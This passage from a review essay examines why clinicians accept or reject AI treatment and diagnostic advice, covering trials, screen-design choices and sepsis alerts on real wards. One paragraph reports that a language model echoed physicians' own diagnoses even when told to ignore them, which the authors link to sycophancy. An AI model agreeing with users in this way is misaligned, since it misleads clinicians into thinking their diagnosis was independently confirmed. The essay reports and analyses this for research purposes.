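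In 14 of the negotiating group's 36 decisions, clinicians accepted the advice on fluids or on vasopressors but not both. Others agreed with a treatment but changed the dose or postponed it. One would have given fluid first and started norepinephrine a couple of hours later if the patient had not responded. These clinicians rated the advice as more useful than the other clinicians did (4.6 compared with 2.8 out of 7), perhaps because they could use part of a recommendation they disliked as a whole.

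The AI had no influence on 45 of the 72 decisions. Nobody knew whether its advice was good, so it is unclear whether this should cause alarm.

### Good advice left unused

Trials of diagnosis can compare physicians' answers with correct ones. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 American physicians in general medical specialties had an hour to work through up to six written cases. All could use their normal reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders awarded points for plausible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

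Physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 scored 92% when the researchers gave it the cases themselves, an adjusted 16 points higher than physicians without it (95% confidence interval 2 to 30). The physicians given GPT-4 did use it, since all 22 whose chat records survived had done so.

The physicians may never have seen the GPT-4 answers that scored 92%, so their results don't show that they ignored good advice. The researchers had refined their instructions to GPT-4 over several attempts, while the physicians wrote their own. Sánchez points out that the trial did not test any of the proposed explanations, which include poor prompting, attachment to a first diagnosis and dismissal of correct suggestions. Typing in too little of the case is probably not the main problem. In a related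 study, physicians who pasted in whole cases scored no better than those who typed short queries, according to the news report *Physicians case entry styles when using GPT 4 chatbots*.

Later trials were more favourable, and not only because they used newer models. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians made management decisions rather than diagnoses, which is closer to the task in sepsis. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2) and took about two minutes longer per case, according to the review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a version of GPT-4 built to collaborate with physicians on a diagnosis also helped.

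The clearest evidence on AI advice that physicians don't use comes from kidney medicine. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, diagnosed complex written cases. One group worked without AI. The other gave an answer, saw a suggestion from GPT-5 and could then revise. An answer counted as right if the correct diagnosis was among the participant's top three.

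| Trial | Physicians without AI | Physicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| *From Tool to Teammate* | 75% | 82% and 85% (two ways of working) | 90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

The trials scored answers differently, so the percentages can be compared only within a row. In each row, physicians with AI did worse than the AI alone.

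In the kidney trial, GPT-5 was right in 178 cases in which the participant's first answer was wrong. After seeing its suggestions, participants corrected 85 of these answers and stayed wrong in the other 93, a relative AI reliance of 48% in Schemmer and colleagues' terms. Poor prompting can't explain the uncorrected answers, because the researchers had prepared the suggestions in advance.

Participants rarely made the opposite mistake of following wrong advice. Only one of 69 right answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion, although the 69 appear to include cases in which GPT-5 agreed with the participant, which would make participants look more resistant to bad advice than they were. Bentegeac and colleagues connect the unused advice with *I Double Checked It with My Own Knowledge* (Kerman, Siden and colleagues, 2026), whose interviews suggest that physicians filter a chatbot's output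 through the reasoning they already have. Training may help. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial that Bentegeac and colleagues also cite, physicians who had taken a course on AI scored 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% without. But every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show how much of the gain came from the course.

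### Advice that adds nothing

One reason physicians set aside correct advice is that it tells them what they already know. Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, took three physicians and two advanced practice providers through a hypothetical case of septic shock. The five were sceptical of AI for the first fluids and for routine antibiotics, which protocols already cover. They were more open to it for later fluids, steroids and the choice of vasopressor, often provided they could trust the data. Five people are too few to generalise from, but the distinction makes sense.

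Ignoring advice that matches the physician's plan does no harm in that case, because the treatment would be the same. It could do harm later if she gets into the habit of skipping the advice and misses a recommendation that differs from her plan. None of these studies followed clinicians long enough to find out whether this happens.

Clinicians also seem to prefer advice that agrees with them, even if they don't need it. In *Exploring the Integration of AI in Sepsis Management* (2023), Micocci, Kettley-linsell and colleagues found this preference among nine intensive care clinicians and nurses in London. One attending physician said that a program could win clinicians over by showing that it made the same decisions as they did 95% of the time, because it could then run at night without waking them. Such a program might save work, but if physicians value it for agreeing with them, they will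 be least receptive when it could correct a mistake.

### What the physician can find out at the bedside

Eleven of the 24 clinicians in the 2023 study said they would want to examine the patient before deciding. They mentioned ultrasound and the leg raise, in which lifting the patient's legs sends blood back towards the heart and shows whether extra fluid would improve the circulation. One said that if the AI disagreed about fluid, they would go into the room, do both tests and decide from the results. Others wanted to see how ill the patient looked.

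Information from the bedside is the most convincing reason to overrule a program, but it explains less of the evidence than one might expect. The clinicians in the study saw roughly the same data as the AI, so those who rejected its advice because a scan might have shown something else had not seen that scan either. On a ward, that possibility is a good reason to do the scan, which may then support the advice. The participants in the kidney trial also had only written cases, so bedside information cannot explain the 93 wrong answers they kept.

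### Threats to professional identity

Physicians may also resist advice because it seems to take over their role. Ackerhans (2025), in *Perceived Trust and Professional Identity Threat in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested this with 292 participants and an invented program that predicted sepsis within 48 hours. The scenarios varied in whether the program explained its risk score, gave detailed treatment advice and required the user's signature. Participants then rated statements, including one that using the program would reduce their control over clinical decisions.

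Requiring a signature increased the sense of threat. Explanations increased trust, but their effect on threat is less clear. In the main analysis they increased threat directly, perhaps because understanding the program made it seem a more credible rival, whereas a simpler analysis found no overall effect (p = 0.43).

The experiment is weak evidence about why intensivists reject advice. Of the 292 participants, 278 were medical students and only eight were physicians. The average threat score was low, at 1.9 out of 5, and nobody had to accept or reject a recommendation. The experiment shows that some design choices make future physicians slightly more uneasy, but it does not show that this unease changes treatment.

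Physicians may set aside correct AI advice because they worry about what their colleagues will think. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, Yang, Dai and colleagues asked 276 practising clinicians to judge a physician described in a short text. The clinicians rated the physician's clinical skill at 5.93 out of 7 when the text did not mention AI and at 3.79 when the physician used generative AI as the main decision-making tool. The rating fell less when the text described the AI as a way to verify decisions. A physician who expects this judgement has a motive to keep to her own plan even if she thinks the AI is right, but the experiment did not test whether anyone acts on that motive.

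### Doubt about the data and the model

Intensive care clinicians complain about the data AI programs use. An emergency physician told Darla and colleagues that "there's a lot of garbage when it comes to vital signs", and others worried about careless documentation and patients who are rare in the training data. Darla and colleagues also surveyed 57 acute care clinicians, about two-thirds of them from intensive care. Three-quarters would trust AI advice for a stable ward patient, but only 44% would for a critically ill patient in intensive care. Fewer than half (47%) agreed that AI gives reliable insights. The respondents were volunteers answering hypothetical questions, so the drop in trust with sicker patients is more informative than the exact percentages.

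In the 2023 study, clinicians objected to the model as well as the data. The model sometimes recommended 75 millilitres of fluid over four hours, which one participant compared to "sprinkling water on her". It did so because the developers had divided past doses into groups with roughly equal numbers in each. Most four-hour blocks included little fluid, so most groups covered small doses. Several clinicians also refused to commit to a risky treatment for four hours when they would normally reassess the patient after one or two.

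Eight participants expected the program to follow the guidelines, which call for fluid before vasopressors. One rejected a recommendation to start a vasopressor, saying, "We never jump straight to vasopressors." That may have been a mistake, because some evidence supports starting them early. But when a program departs from a guideline without explanation, the physician can't tell whether it has found a better treatment or made an error. Some participants said that a randomised trial would persuade them. The researchers describe a circular problem in which clinicians want such a trial before they follow the advice, but the trial can't show a benefit unless they follow it.

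### Hours on shift

Physicians can also miss the AI's advice because they don't open the program. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial, published in Nature Medicine, of a system called SHAKED in a busy emergency department. The system is built from several language models. Over four weeks, physicians' use of it fell from 68% to 30% of cases. Reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, so bad advice probably doesn't explain the drop.

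Each additional hour on shift reduced the odds that a physician would open the system by 28% (odds ratio 0.72, 95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.83). A physician who opened it for half of her patients at the start of a shift would open it for about one in five after four hours.

Yesil attributes this to fatigue, but he reports hours worked, not tiredness. Physicians may also use the tool less later in a shift because more patients are waiting or because they already know the patients they are treating. Fatigue within a shift also doesn't easily explain why use fell over four weeks. It seems more likely that the novelty faded or that physicians decided the tool wasn't worth the time. The odds of physicians using it were about three times as high for radiology consultations, so they were still choosing where it might help. Emergency clinicians in *Understanding acute vertigo in emergency care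 in a large London teaching hospital* likewise said that a tool that added to their time pressure would probably go unused.

### When is rejection reasonable?

Some of these causes are good reasons to reject advice, and a physician with a good reason will still sometimes reject advice that was right. Suppose there are two options, the program is right with probability $p_A$, the physician is right with probability $p_D$, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the probability that the program is right is

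$$\frac{p_A(1-p_D)}{p_A(1-p_D)+p_D(1-p_A)}$$

If the program is right 80% of the time and a physician who has examined the patient is right 85% of the time, the program will be right in about 41% of their disagreements (0.12 / (0.12 + 0.17)). She should therefore keep her own plan whenever they disagree, unless something about the case suggests otherwise. An experimenter would still count the 41% of cases in which she rejected correct advice as under-reliance.

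Physicians also have reason to be cautious about the sepsis programs that researchers have tested. In the six difficult cases described earlier, the program's first choice was the best plan in only about two. Rejecting safe advice is also weaker evidence of under-reliance when no treatment is clearly better (equipoise), which may explain some of the 29% of safe recommendations that physicians in the simulated ward stopped. One clinician in the 2023 study said "I think it's a coin toss anyway" when accepting a vasopressor in place of fluid, and rejecting it would have been just as defensible.

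The same argument favors deferring to the program when it is clearly more accurate than the physician. In the kidney trial, participants with AI got about a quarter of their first answers right, while GPT-5 alone was right in 77% of cases. They would have done better by deferring to it far more often, though they may have had no way of knowing that.

The defence also assumes that physicians reject advice selectively. In the 2023 study, clinicians mostly brought a fixed level of trust or scepticism to the program and rarely adjusted it for the type of patient, so their trust had little of what Lee and See call resolution. Whether the advice suits a patient can depend on a faulty blood pressure reading or a weak heart on ultrasound, but not on a colleague's opinion of physicians who use AI or on whether the physician is in the seventh hour of a shift. The man's physician might refuse the half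 litre because a scan shows his heart barely contracting, and a colleague could check that reason against the scan. But if she refuses because she never follows the program, she will also refuse the fluid when he needs it.

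## Which designs make AI advice improve judgement?

Physicians can follow AI advice too readily or dismiss it too readily, and a change to the screen that corrects one error can worsen the other. Suppose there are two options and a program picks the right one with probability $p$. A new design then lowers the share of its advice that physicians follow by $d$, for right and wrong advice alike. They lose $pd$ correct decisions and gain $(1-p)d$, so their share of correct decisions changes by

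$$(1-p)d-pd=-(2p-1)d$$

If the program is right 80% of the time and $d$ is ten percentage points, physicians make six fewer correct decisions in every 100. The same caution would help if the program were usually wrong. To improve judgement in both situations, a design has to help physicians tell good advice from bad, or lead them to a better plan than either they or the program started with.

### Supporting decisions that guidelines leave open

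Designers have to choose which decision to support before they choose how to support it. In their study of reasoning cues, Sivaraman and colleagues asked clinicians on intensive care teams, and the fellows who had tried the AI screens, what kinds of AI information they would find useful. The clinicians saw little use for it when sepsis is first suspected. Protocols already call for starting fluids, vasopressors and antibiotics, and one physician thought that a delay at this point does far more harm than overtreatment.

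Clinicians were more interested in AI advice on decisions that vary from one physician to the next, such as how much fluid to give later and in what order to withdraw treatments as a patient recovers. One clinician called a specialised unit "an evidence-free zone". Physicians use ultrasound and the leg raise to judge whether fluid will help, but they can interpret the results differently. One clinician suggested that an AI prediction of the patient's response could add some structure. Many clinicians also withdraw treatments one at a time to be safe. One fellow thought it bold to give diuretics to a patient still on vasopressors, and found it helpful that the AI associated this plan with survival.

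A cue's usefulness also depended on what the physician was trying to do at the time. One fellow thought death was the only outcome that mattered for such sick patients, while another was mainly thinking about getting them off vasopressors. Fellows wanted to form their own impression before seeing a list of unusual findings, and one would have gone back to a patient's abnormal heart rate only if the first plan had failed. They wanted the AI to confirm the guideline for routine decisions and, for complex ones, to provide what one of them called "true data", meaning figures from identifiable groups of similar patients.

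These are opinions about usefulness, which earlier experiments found to be a poor guide to how physicians use information. The preference for advice on complex decisions is also a problem for developers, because Sivaraman and colleagues' program may be least able to help with those decisions. When they scored it on old records, its estimated advantage over physicians disappeared in two kinds of complex case.

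Some of the features the fellows wanted would remove a benefit the researchers had observed. One fellow wanted the program to predict what they were going to do and delete the options no reasonable physician would choose. For Richard, the patient with too much fluid in his body, this filter might have deleted diuretics, which only one of the six fellows without AI had considered. Physicians can't ask for a reminder of something they haven't thought of, so developers shouldn't base the design on users' preferences alone.

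### Seeing the advice before or after deciding

Many of the physicians in the experiments on wrong advice saw the advice before they had made up their own minds. An obvious remedy is to make them decide first. This is an example of a cognitive forcing function, a feature that interrupts quick agreement and makes people think. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three such functions in a nutrition task with people recruited online. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Taken together, these designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation straight away. However, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more.

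Hospitals need designs that reduce overreliance without making physicians reject correct advice. *Who Goes First?* (2022) compared showing the AI's answer before and after 19 veterinary radiologists recorded a provisional answer about whether particular findings were present in animals' scans. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. Because the AI was more accurate than the radiologists, an equal fall in agreement with its right and wrong answers would have made their decisions worse, by the calculation above. Showing the AI's answer first produced only marginal gains, because the radiologists also followed its mistakes.

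The best comparison in physicians comes from the trial of a collaborative version of GPT-4 described earlier, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026). In it, 70 American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, had an hour for up to six written cases. One group saw the AI's analysis before answering. The other answered first, pasted the case and their answers into the program, and could then revise those answers. In both groups, the program could also produce a table of the physician's diagnoses and its own, with the evidence for and against each.

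| | Unaided first answers | AI first | Physician first |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average score** | 75% | 85% | 82% |
| **Average time per case** | – | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |

The difference between the two orders was 3 percentage points in favour of showing the AI first (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). The researchers had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, so it can't rule out a smaller advantage that would still matter. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the part of the score closest to a treatment decision, physicians who saw the AI first did 8.9 points better (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16), even though critics of automation bias worry most about that order.

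This result deserves some caution. Six physicians, all in the group that answered first, did not follow the instructions in every case, and some of them did not enter their own answers into the program. The program also failed to display the joint table in 10% of that group's cases. The 75% average for unaided answers comes from the same group's first answers, so its improvement to 82% includes any gain from a second look at the case as well as any gain from the AI.

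The trial also found that physicians can anchor the AI, a problem that people concerned about order usually overlook. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had received them beforehand, but in only 3% when it worked independently. The physician's diagnoses sometimes influenced the AI even when it had been told to disregard them. Everett and colleagues connect this with sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. A physician who reads such a list may think a second opinion has confirmed her diagnosis when the program has partly copied it. Developers could avoid this by having the program finish its analysis before it receives hers, even if she doesn't see the results until later.

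Committing to an answer before seeing the advice may also make correct advice easier to dismiss. In the kidney trial described earlier, participants answered first and then kept about half of their wrong answers after GPT-5 had suggested the right one. *The Devil’s Advocate* suggests a possible reason, which is that late advice invites physicians to compare it directly with their own judgement. This makes a contradiction more noticeable and may threaten senior experts in particular. But the kidney trial had no group that saw the advice first, so participants might have rejected just as much of it in that order.

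It is unclear from the evidence whether the physician treating the man with pneumonia should choose a dose before or after seeing the program's. Choosing first gives her a dose to compare with the program's, which probably helped the intensivists in the simulated ward catch extreme errors, but it may also make her less willing to accept a good correction. Catching errors matters more if the dangerous ones are large and rare, while accepting corrections matters more if the program is usually right when the two disagree.

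### One option or several

A screen can present one plan or several. Presenting one may be better because choosing among several takes effort, and people who find a choice difficult may stay with what they were already doing. A 1995 experiment by Redelmeier and Shafir supported this. When physicians could either refer a patient with hip pain to a surgeon or refer him and also try another drug, 47% chose to try the drug. When there were two drugs to choose from, only 28% chose to try either.

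Thirty years later, in *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, Altinger, Maher and colleagues (2025) found the opposite. In their study, which did not involve AI, 402 American primary care physicians saw an updated version of the hip case and a new one, in which a patient with back pain asked for more oxycodone, an opioid, and an alert suggested anti-inflammatory drugs instead. Across both cases, physicians chose an alternative to the existing plan 44.0% of the time when they saw one drug and 62.1% when they saw at least two (adjusted odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.09 to 3.30).

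The back pain case shows how the number of drugs mattered. The last column shows what would happen if physicians picked at random from all the options on the screen, including the opioid.

| Anti-inflammatory drugs offered | Chose one of them | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| **One** | 30.5% | 50% |
| **Two** | 55.2% | 67% |
| **Three** | 58.8% | 75% |
| **Four** | 55.2% | 80% |

A longer list gives a careless physician more chances to pick an alternative, which could explain part of the rise from one drug to two. It can't easily explain the whole pattern, because random choice would have kept raising the share as the list grew. Altinger and colleagues suggest that physicians may have grouped the drugs into anti-inflammatories and everything else, and taken the larger group as an implicit recommendation.

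The trial's conclusion that offering several alternatives may improve care goes beyond its evidence. The cases were designed so that the existing plan and the alternatives were all reasonable, and physicians were told that there was no single right answer. The trial therefore measured how often physicians changed the plan, not whether the change was good for the patient.

In the six difficult sepsis cases, by contrast, physicians who saw one recommendation did somewhat better than those who saw several options, although the difference was not significant. The two results may be more compatible than they seem, because Altinger and colleagues' suggestions all favoured an anti-inflammatory over an opioid, while the options in the sepsis experiment could conflict, and physicians complained when they did. In Spitzer and colleagues' radiology experiment, radiologists followed far more of GPT-4's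 mistakes when it gave five possible diagnoses than when it gave one.

The number of options may therefore matter less than whether they agree. A screen for the man with pneumonia could offer two plans that both withhold fluid, one with norepinephrine alone and one that adds vasopressin. His physician would have some choice, but the advice about fluid would be consistent. If the second plan instead gave half a litre, she would have to work out why the program favoured opposite treatments. An experiment could compare these two screens, which show the same number of plans.

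Telling physicians only what to avoid has little support. In the sepsis experiment, 23 physicians said they would prefer advice on what to do. Sivaraman and colleagues reported that that group also made the fewest optimal choices.

### How reliable is the program for this patient?

Developers usually describe a program's reliability with one figure for overall accuracy, which gives a physician little help with an individual patient. Suppose a program is right about fluids for 80% of patients overall. It is right for 90% of those without heart failure, who make up three-quarters of the total, but only 50% of those with it. A physician working alone is right for 70% of patients in each group.

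If she knows only the overall figure, her best policy is to follow the program every time, and she will be right for 80% of her patients. If she knows both figures, she can follow it for patients without heart failure and use her own judgement for the others:

$$0.75\times0.90+0.25\times0.70=0.85$$

She now does better than she or the program would alone, although neither has become any more accurate.

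*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026) reports an experiment with 272 participants that compared five ways of communicating an AI's performance. Showing the AI's overall accuracy did not improve decisions. Participants did better when they saw how the AI had performed on earlier cases similar to the current one, especially when the AI was confident but wrong. A confidence score can't warn users of these errors because it comes from the same model that made them.

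The paper is about physicians' use of AI, but its abstract describes the people in the experiment only as "participants", so the result may not apply to physicians. Four of its five authors had also worked on *Beyond Predictions* (2025), which examined how an AI can communicate its strengths and weaknesses to the people it works with.

The participants did not report understanding the system any better, and the researchers take this to mean that people learn to calibrate their trust through exposure. The experiment on false drug labels casts doubt on this, because its physicians saw 60 outcomes and still believed a meaningless label. However, they had to keep track of the outcomes themselves, whereas a display of past performance summarizes them. The display may have helped because people could act on it without learning anything about the system.

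In the trial of behavioural nudges described earlier, physicians also did better when they saw a benchmark score together with an estimated accuracy for each recommendation. If an overall score like this has no effect by itself, the estimates for individual recommendations probably produced most of that gain.

Another option is to show how uncertain each AI prediction is. *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023) tested this with people who made predictions from data on credit, census records and student performance. AI predictions made them much more accurate. Adding the uncertainty improved their accuracy slightly further, though this gain was barely significant (p = 0.049). Their confidence also matched their accuracy best when they saw the uncertainty. The tasks were not medical, and other experiments on uncertainty displays have had mixed results.

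Both kinds of display are harder to build for sepsis treatment than for diagnosis. Reporting that a program was right for 50% of similar patients requires knowing which of its past recommendations were right, and nobody knows that for doses of fluid. Developers could instead score the program on old records of patients with similar problems and show the results, but those estimates are uncertain and share the weaknesses of the records. The accuracy figure is also imprecise when there are few similar patients. If a panel of experts had judged the program right for 10 of 20 similar patients, its true accuracy for such patients could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%.

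### Help with the steps before a decision

The designs described so far give the physician a judgement and try to improve how she uses it. A program can also help her earlier, while she is gathering information or weighing possible explanations. In 2024, Shao Zhang and colleagues presented SepsisLab, a system for diagnosing sepsis early. It predicts how a patient's risk will change, shows how uncertain the prediction is, and suggests which laboratory tests would reduce that uncertainty. They designed it after studying why clinicians had abandoned an existing sepsis predictor.

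The same idea could apply to treatment. Let $p$ be the probability that fluid would improve the circulation of the man with pneumonia. A test gives result $r$ with probability $P(r)$, after which the probability becomes $p_r$. A simple measure of uncertainty is $p(1-p)$, which is highest at 50% and zero when the answer is certain. On average, the test reduces it by

$$p(1-p)-\sum_r P(r)\,p_r(1-p_r)$$

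Suppose $p$ is 50%. An ultrasound scan of his heart would move it to 80% or 20%, with equal probability, so uncertainty would fall from 0.25 to 0.16. A repeat lactate test would move it only to 55% or 45%, and uncertainty would hardly change, so the program would suggest the scan.

Advice about which test to do next suits intensivists, many of whom give a little treatment and watch the response when they are unsure. The physician can also disagree with the program about whether to give fluid and still benefit from the scan. But the test that reduces uncertainty most isn't always the most useful. Because the patient's lungs are so bad, his physician might give fluid only if it had at least a 90% chance of helping. Neither scan result would then change her plan. There is also little evidence for SepsisLab itself. Six clinicians evaluated a prototype, and the study did not measure whether their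 diagnoses improved.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), a newer experiment, measured how similar prompts affect diagnosis in primary care. Thirteen Spanish family physicians conducted 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. A language model played the patients and revealed only what the physicians asked about. In about half of the consultations, an AI assistant listened and suggested questions, examinations and possible diagnoses as the conversation went on.

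Physicians included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it (adjusted difference 12.3 points, 95% confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6). Their first choice was correct in 57.0% of consultations with the assistant and 47.8% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Consultations took 10.7% longer with the assistant.

The researchers also ran the assistant during the other consultations without showing physicians its output, which is a good way to measure how often they would make the same mistakes on their own. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, physicians' first diagnosis matched it 38.8% of the time if they hadn't seen it and 55.8% if they had. The difference was not significant (p = 0.09), but the study was too small to rule out overreliance on that scale, which would be a serious problem.

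The assistant displayed prompts and diagnoses together, so we can't tell whether the benefit came from better questions. The researchers could have tested the prompts separately by showing some physicians the suggested questions and examinations without the diagnoses. The comparison also favoured the assistant, because physicians without it could not use any reference sources. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

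Tim Miller went further in 2023 when he proposed "evaluative AI". He argued that programs should stop recommending answers and instead give people evidence for and against the hypotheses they are considering. If the man's physician were considering more fluid, the program might list his low urine output and low blood pressure as reasons to give it, and his heart failure, rising oxygen need and the three litres he has already had as reasons not to. She would weigh the evidence herself, and she could check each item in his notes, which makes this kind of support easier to verify than a predicted death rate.

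Experiments with physicians have exposed two weaknesses in Miller's proposal. If the program responds only to the physician's own hypotheses, it won't show her the one she has missed, such as diuretics for Richard. The AI's anchoring on physicians' diagnoses also suggests that a language model may find too much evidence for a hypothesis if it is told that she favours it. The table in Everett and colleagues' trial partly avoids both problems by including the program's own diagnoses as well as the physician's. That system also gave a ranked list of diagnoses, so its success doesn't show that evidence alone would have been enough.

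### Designing a screen for one decision

Sivaraman and colleagues turned their findings into a four-step procedure: choose the task, choose the patterns of influence that would improve reasoning about it, select cues that tend to produce those patterns, and refine the design with its users. Suppose developers apply it to the man with pneumonia on his third day. A low dose of norepinephrine keeps his blood pressure steady, but he has retained six litres of fluid and still needs a lot of oxygen. His physician could give a diuretic now or wait until he no longer needs norepinephrine.

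This task is suitable because physicians differ over it and guidelines offer little help. The patient's first hour of treatment would be a poor choice because protocols already cover much of it.

Next, the developers have to know how physicians go wrong. Richard's case suggests that some don't think of diuretics while the patient is on vasopressors, so *considering alternatives* would be a desirable pattern. Others think of both plans but can't decide between them. For them, the developers would want *plan preference*, in which the AI's information helps a physician choose. The developers might also want the physician to look at Richard's heart again before committing to a plan.

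These aims point to three cues. The screen would mention diuretics as an option, flag his heart failure as unusual among similar patients, and compare the outcomes of the two plans. For example, it might show that 8 of 40 similar patients who received a diuretic and one vasopressor died, compared with 10 of 35 who received no fluid, no diuretic and one vasopressor. Showing the counts matters because 20% and 29% look different, but in groups this small the difference could easily be due to chance.

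The developers would have to decide whether to show how often other physicians had chosen each plan. Sivaraman and colleagues see promise in this cue for getting physicians to consider alternatives, since it led several fellows to doubt their first choice. In this case, a low figure could have the opposite effect and discourage the patient's physician from giving a diuretic, so I would leave the cue out of the first version.

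In the last step, intensivists would try the screen, and the developers would ask them whether it supports the right decision, fits their goals and adds to what they know. An intensivist might object that she is choosing between these plans to get the patient off oxygen sooner, not to prevent death this week. The developers could then replace mortality with days on oxygen. Other intensivists might want the screen to stay closed until they had examined the patient and entered their own plan.

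The procedure makes developers state what each cue is for, which is better than adding an explanation and hoping it helps. Its third step relies on links between cues and patterns, each of which the researchers observed in only a few decisions. No step checks whether the resulting treatment is better. The comparison of outcomes is the cue most likely to change the physician's decision here, and the confounding described earlier could easily make it wrong. Intensivists could approve every part of the screen without noticing such an error. The developers would still need an experiment in which experts rate the possible plans beforehand and some physicians decide without the screen.

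### The evidence for each design

| Design | Main evidence | Setting | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Support for discretionary decisions** | Clinicians preferred it (Sivaraman and colleagues) | Intensive care interviews and written cases | Weak: opinions only |
| **Physician decides before seeing advice** | Less agreement with right and wrong advice (*Who Goes First?*); no significant difference in overall score (Everett and colleagues) | Veterinary imaging; written cases in internal medicine | Moderate that order affects agreement; weak that either order is better |
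| **Several options that agree** | More physicians changed the plan (Altinger and colleagues) | Written primary care cases, without AI | Moderate for changing choices; none for better choices |
| **One recommendation instead of several options** | More optimal choices, but not significantly (Sivaraman and colleagues) | Six written sepsis cases | Weak |
| **Overall accuracy figure** | No improvement (*Beyond Confidence Scores*) | Experiment with participants not identified as physicians | Weak for medicine |
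| **Performance on similar past cases** | Better decisions, especially when the AI was confident but wrong (*Beyond Confidence Scores*) | The same experiment | Promising, but weak for medicine |
| **Estimated accuracy of each recommendation, with a benchmark score** | Scores 7.6 points higher in the trial of behavioural nudges | Written diagnostic cases, physicians trained to use AI | Moderate for the combination |
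| **Uncertainty of each prediction** | Small gain in accuracy (*Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*) | Non-medical predictions | Weak |
| **Prompts for questions and examinations** | More correct diagnoses, possible overreliance (Cusacovich and colleagues) | Simulated primary care consultations | Moderate for the whole assistant; unknown for the prompts |
| **Suggesting the most informative test** | Six clinicians evaluated SepsisLab | Prototype for sepsis diagnosis | Very weak |
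| **Evidence for and against each hypothesis** | Miller's proposal; one part of the system tested by Everett and colleagues | Written cases in internal medicine | Not tested separately |

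## What happens when such systems are used on real wards?

Researchers tested most of these designs on written or simulated cases, where a bad decision harms nobody. On a real ward, advice can also fail because nobody has time to read it or because it arrives after the physician has acted. Much of the evidence from real wards concerns sepsis alerts, which do not propose a dose. This evidence can't show whether advice on fluids and vasopressors would save lives, but it shows how hard it is to tell whether an AI system has helped, even with hundreds of thousands of patients.

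### A sepsis alert at five hospitals

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins, monitors patients' records and alerts clinicians to possible sepsis. A 2022 study of TREWS by Adams and colleagues covered more than 590,000 patient encounters, according to the review *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*. The researchers compared patients whose alerts a clinician confirmed within three hours with patients whose alerts were not promptly confirmed.

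Another review, *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, gives the main result. Among 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower after prompt confirmation (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), a relative reduction of 18.7%, after adjustment for differences between patients. Faster treatment could explain the difference. *The Potential of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Prognosis of Sepsis* reports that a companion study by Henry and colleagues from the same year linked TREWS to antibiotics starting 1.85 hours sooner.

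However, the main comparison was between quick and slow responses to an alert, not between having the alert and not having it. The clinicians' behaviour also determined which group each patient fell into. Suppose 2,000 patients with sepsis trigger an alert that does nothing for them. In 1,000, the signs are clear, clinicians confirm 80% of the alerts promptly, and 10% of the patients die. In the other 1,000, the signs are confusing, clinicians confirm only 40% promptly, and 20% die. Mortality is then 13.3% among the 1,200 patients with a prompt confirmation (160 deaths) and 17.5% among the other 800 (140 deaths). The alert therefore appears to cut mortality by about four percentage points, even though it had no effect.

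Adjustment removes this distortion only if the records show how obvious the signs were. The records may also omit that a nurse had too many patients that night, which would delay the confirmation and everything else. The study could also understate the benefit if clinicians responded fastest to the patients who looked most likely to die. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, overstates the evidence when it describes the study as a trial that showed reduced mortality.

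That commentary attributes much of TREWS's good record to the nurses and intensivists who helped design it. For *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (2022), Henry and colleagues interviewed 20 clinicians at a hospital where staff had also had time to get used to the system. When the interviews began, the emergency department had used TREWS for 11 months and the other units, including intensive care, for six. But the effect of design is hard to separate from the effects of all the other differences between hospitals' alerts.

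Evaluations of other systems have found similar associations. ARC Northwest London's *Digital Sepsis Alert* reports that patients flagged by a digital sepsis alert in hospitals in northwest London had 14% lower in-hospital mortality in relative terms and were 35% more likely to receive intravenous antibiotics within an hour. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, summarises a study by Nahass and colleagues in which the software called the hospital's emergency team itself, removing the step at which a busy clinician can overlook the alert. Calls to the team rose and inpatient deaths fell, but this is also an association and was not specific to sepsis.

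### Alerts that repeat what physicians suspect

The Epic Sepsis Model, which hospitals in many countries have used, did much worse. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* also describes an external validation on 38,455 hospitalisations, in which the model detected only 33% of sepsis cases and only 12% of its alerts were correct.

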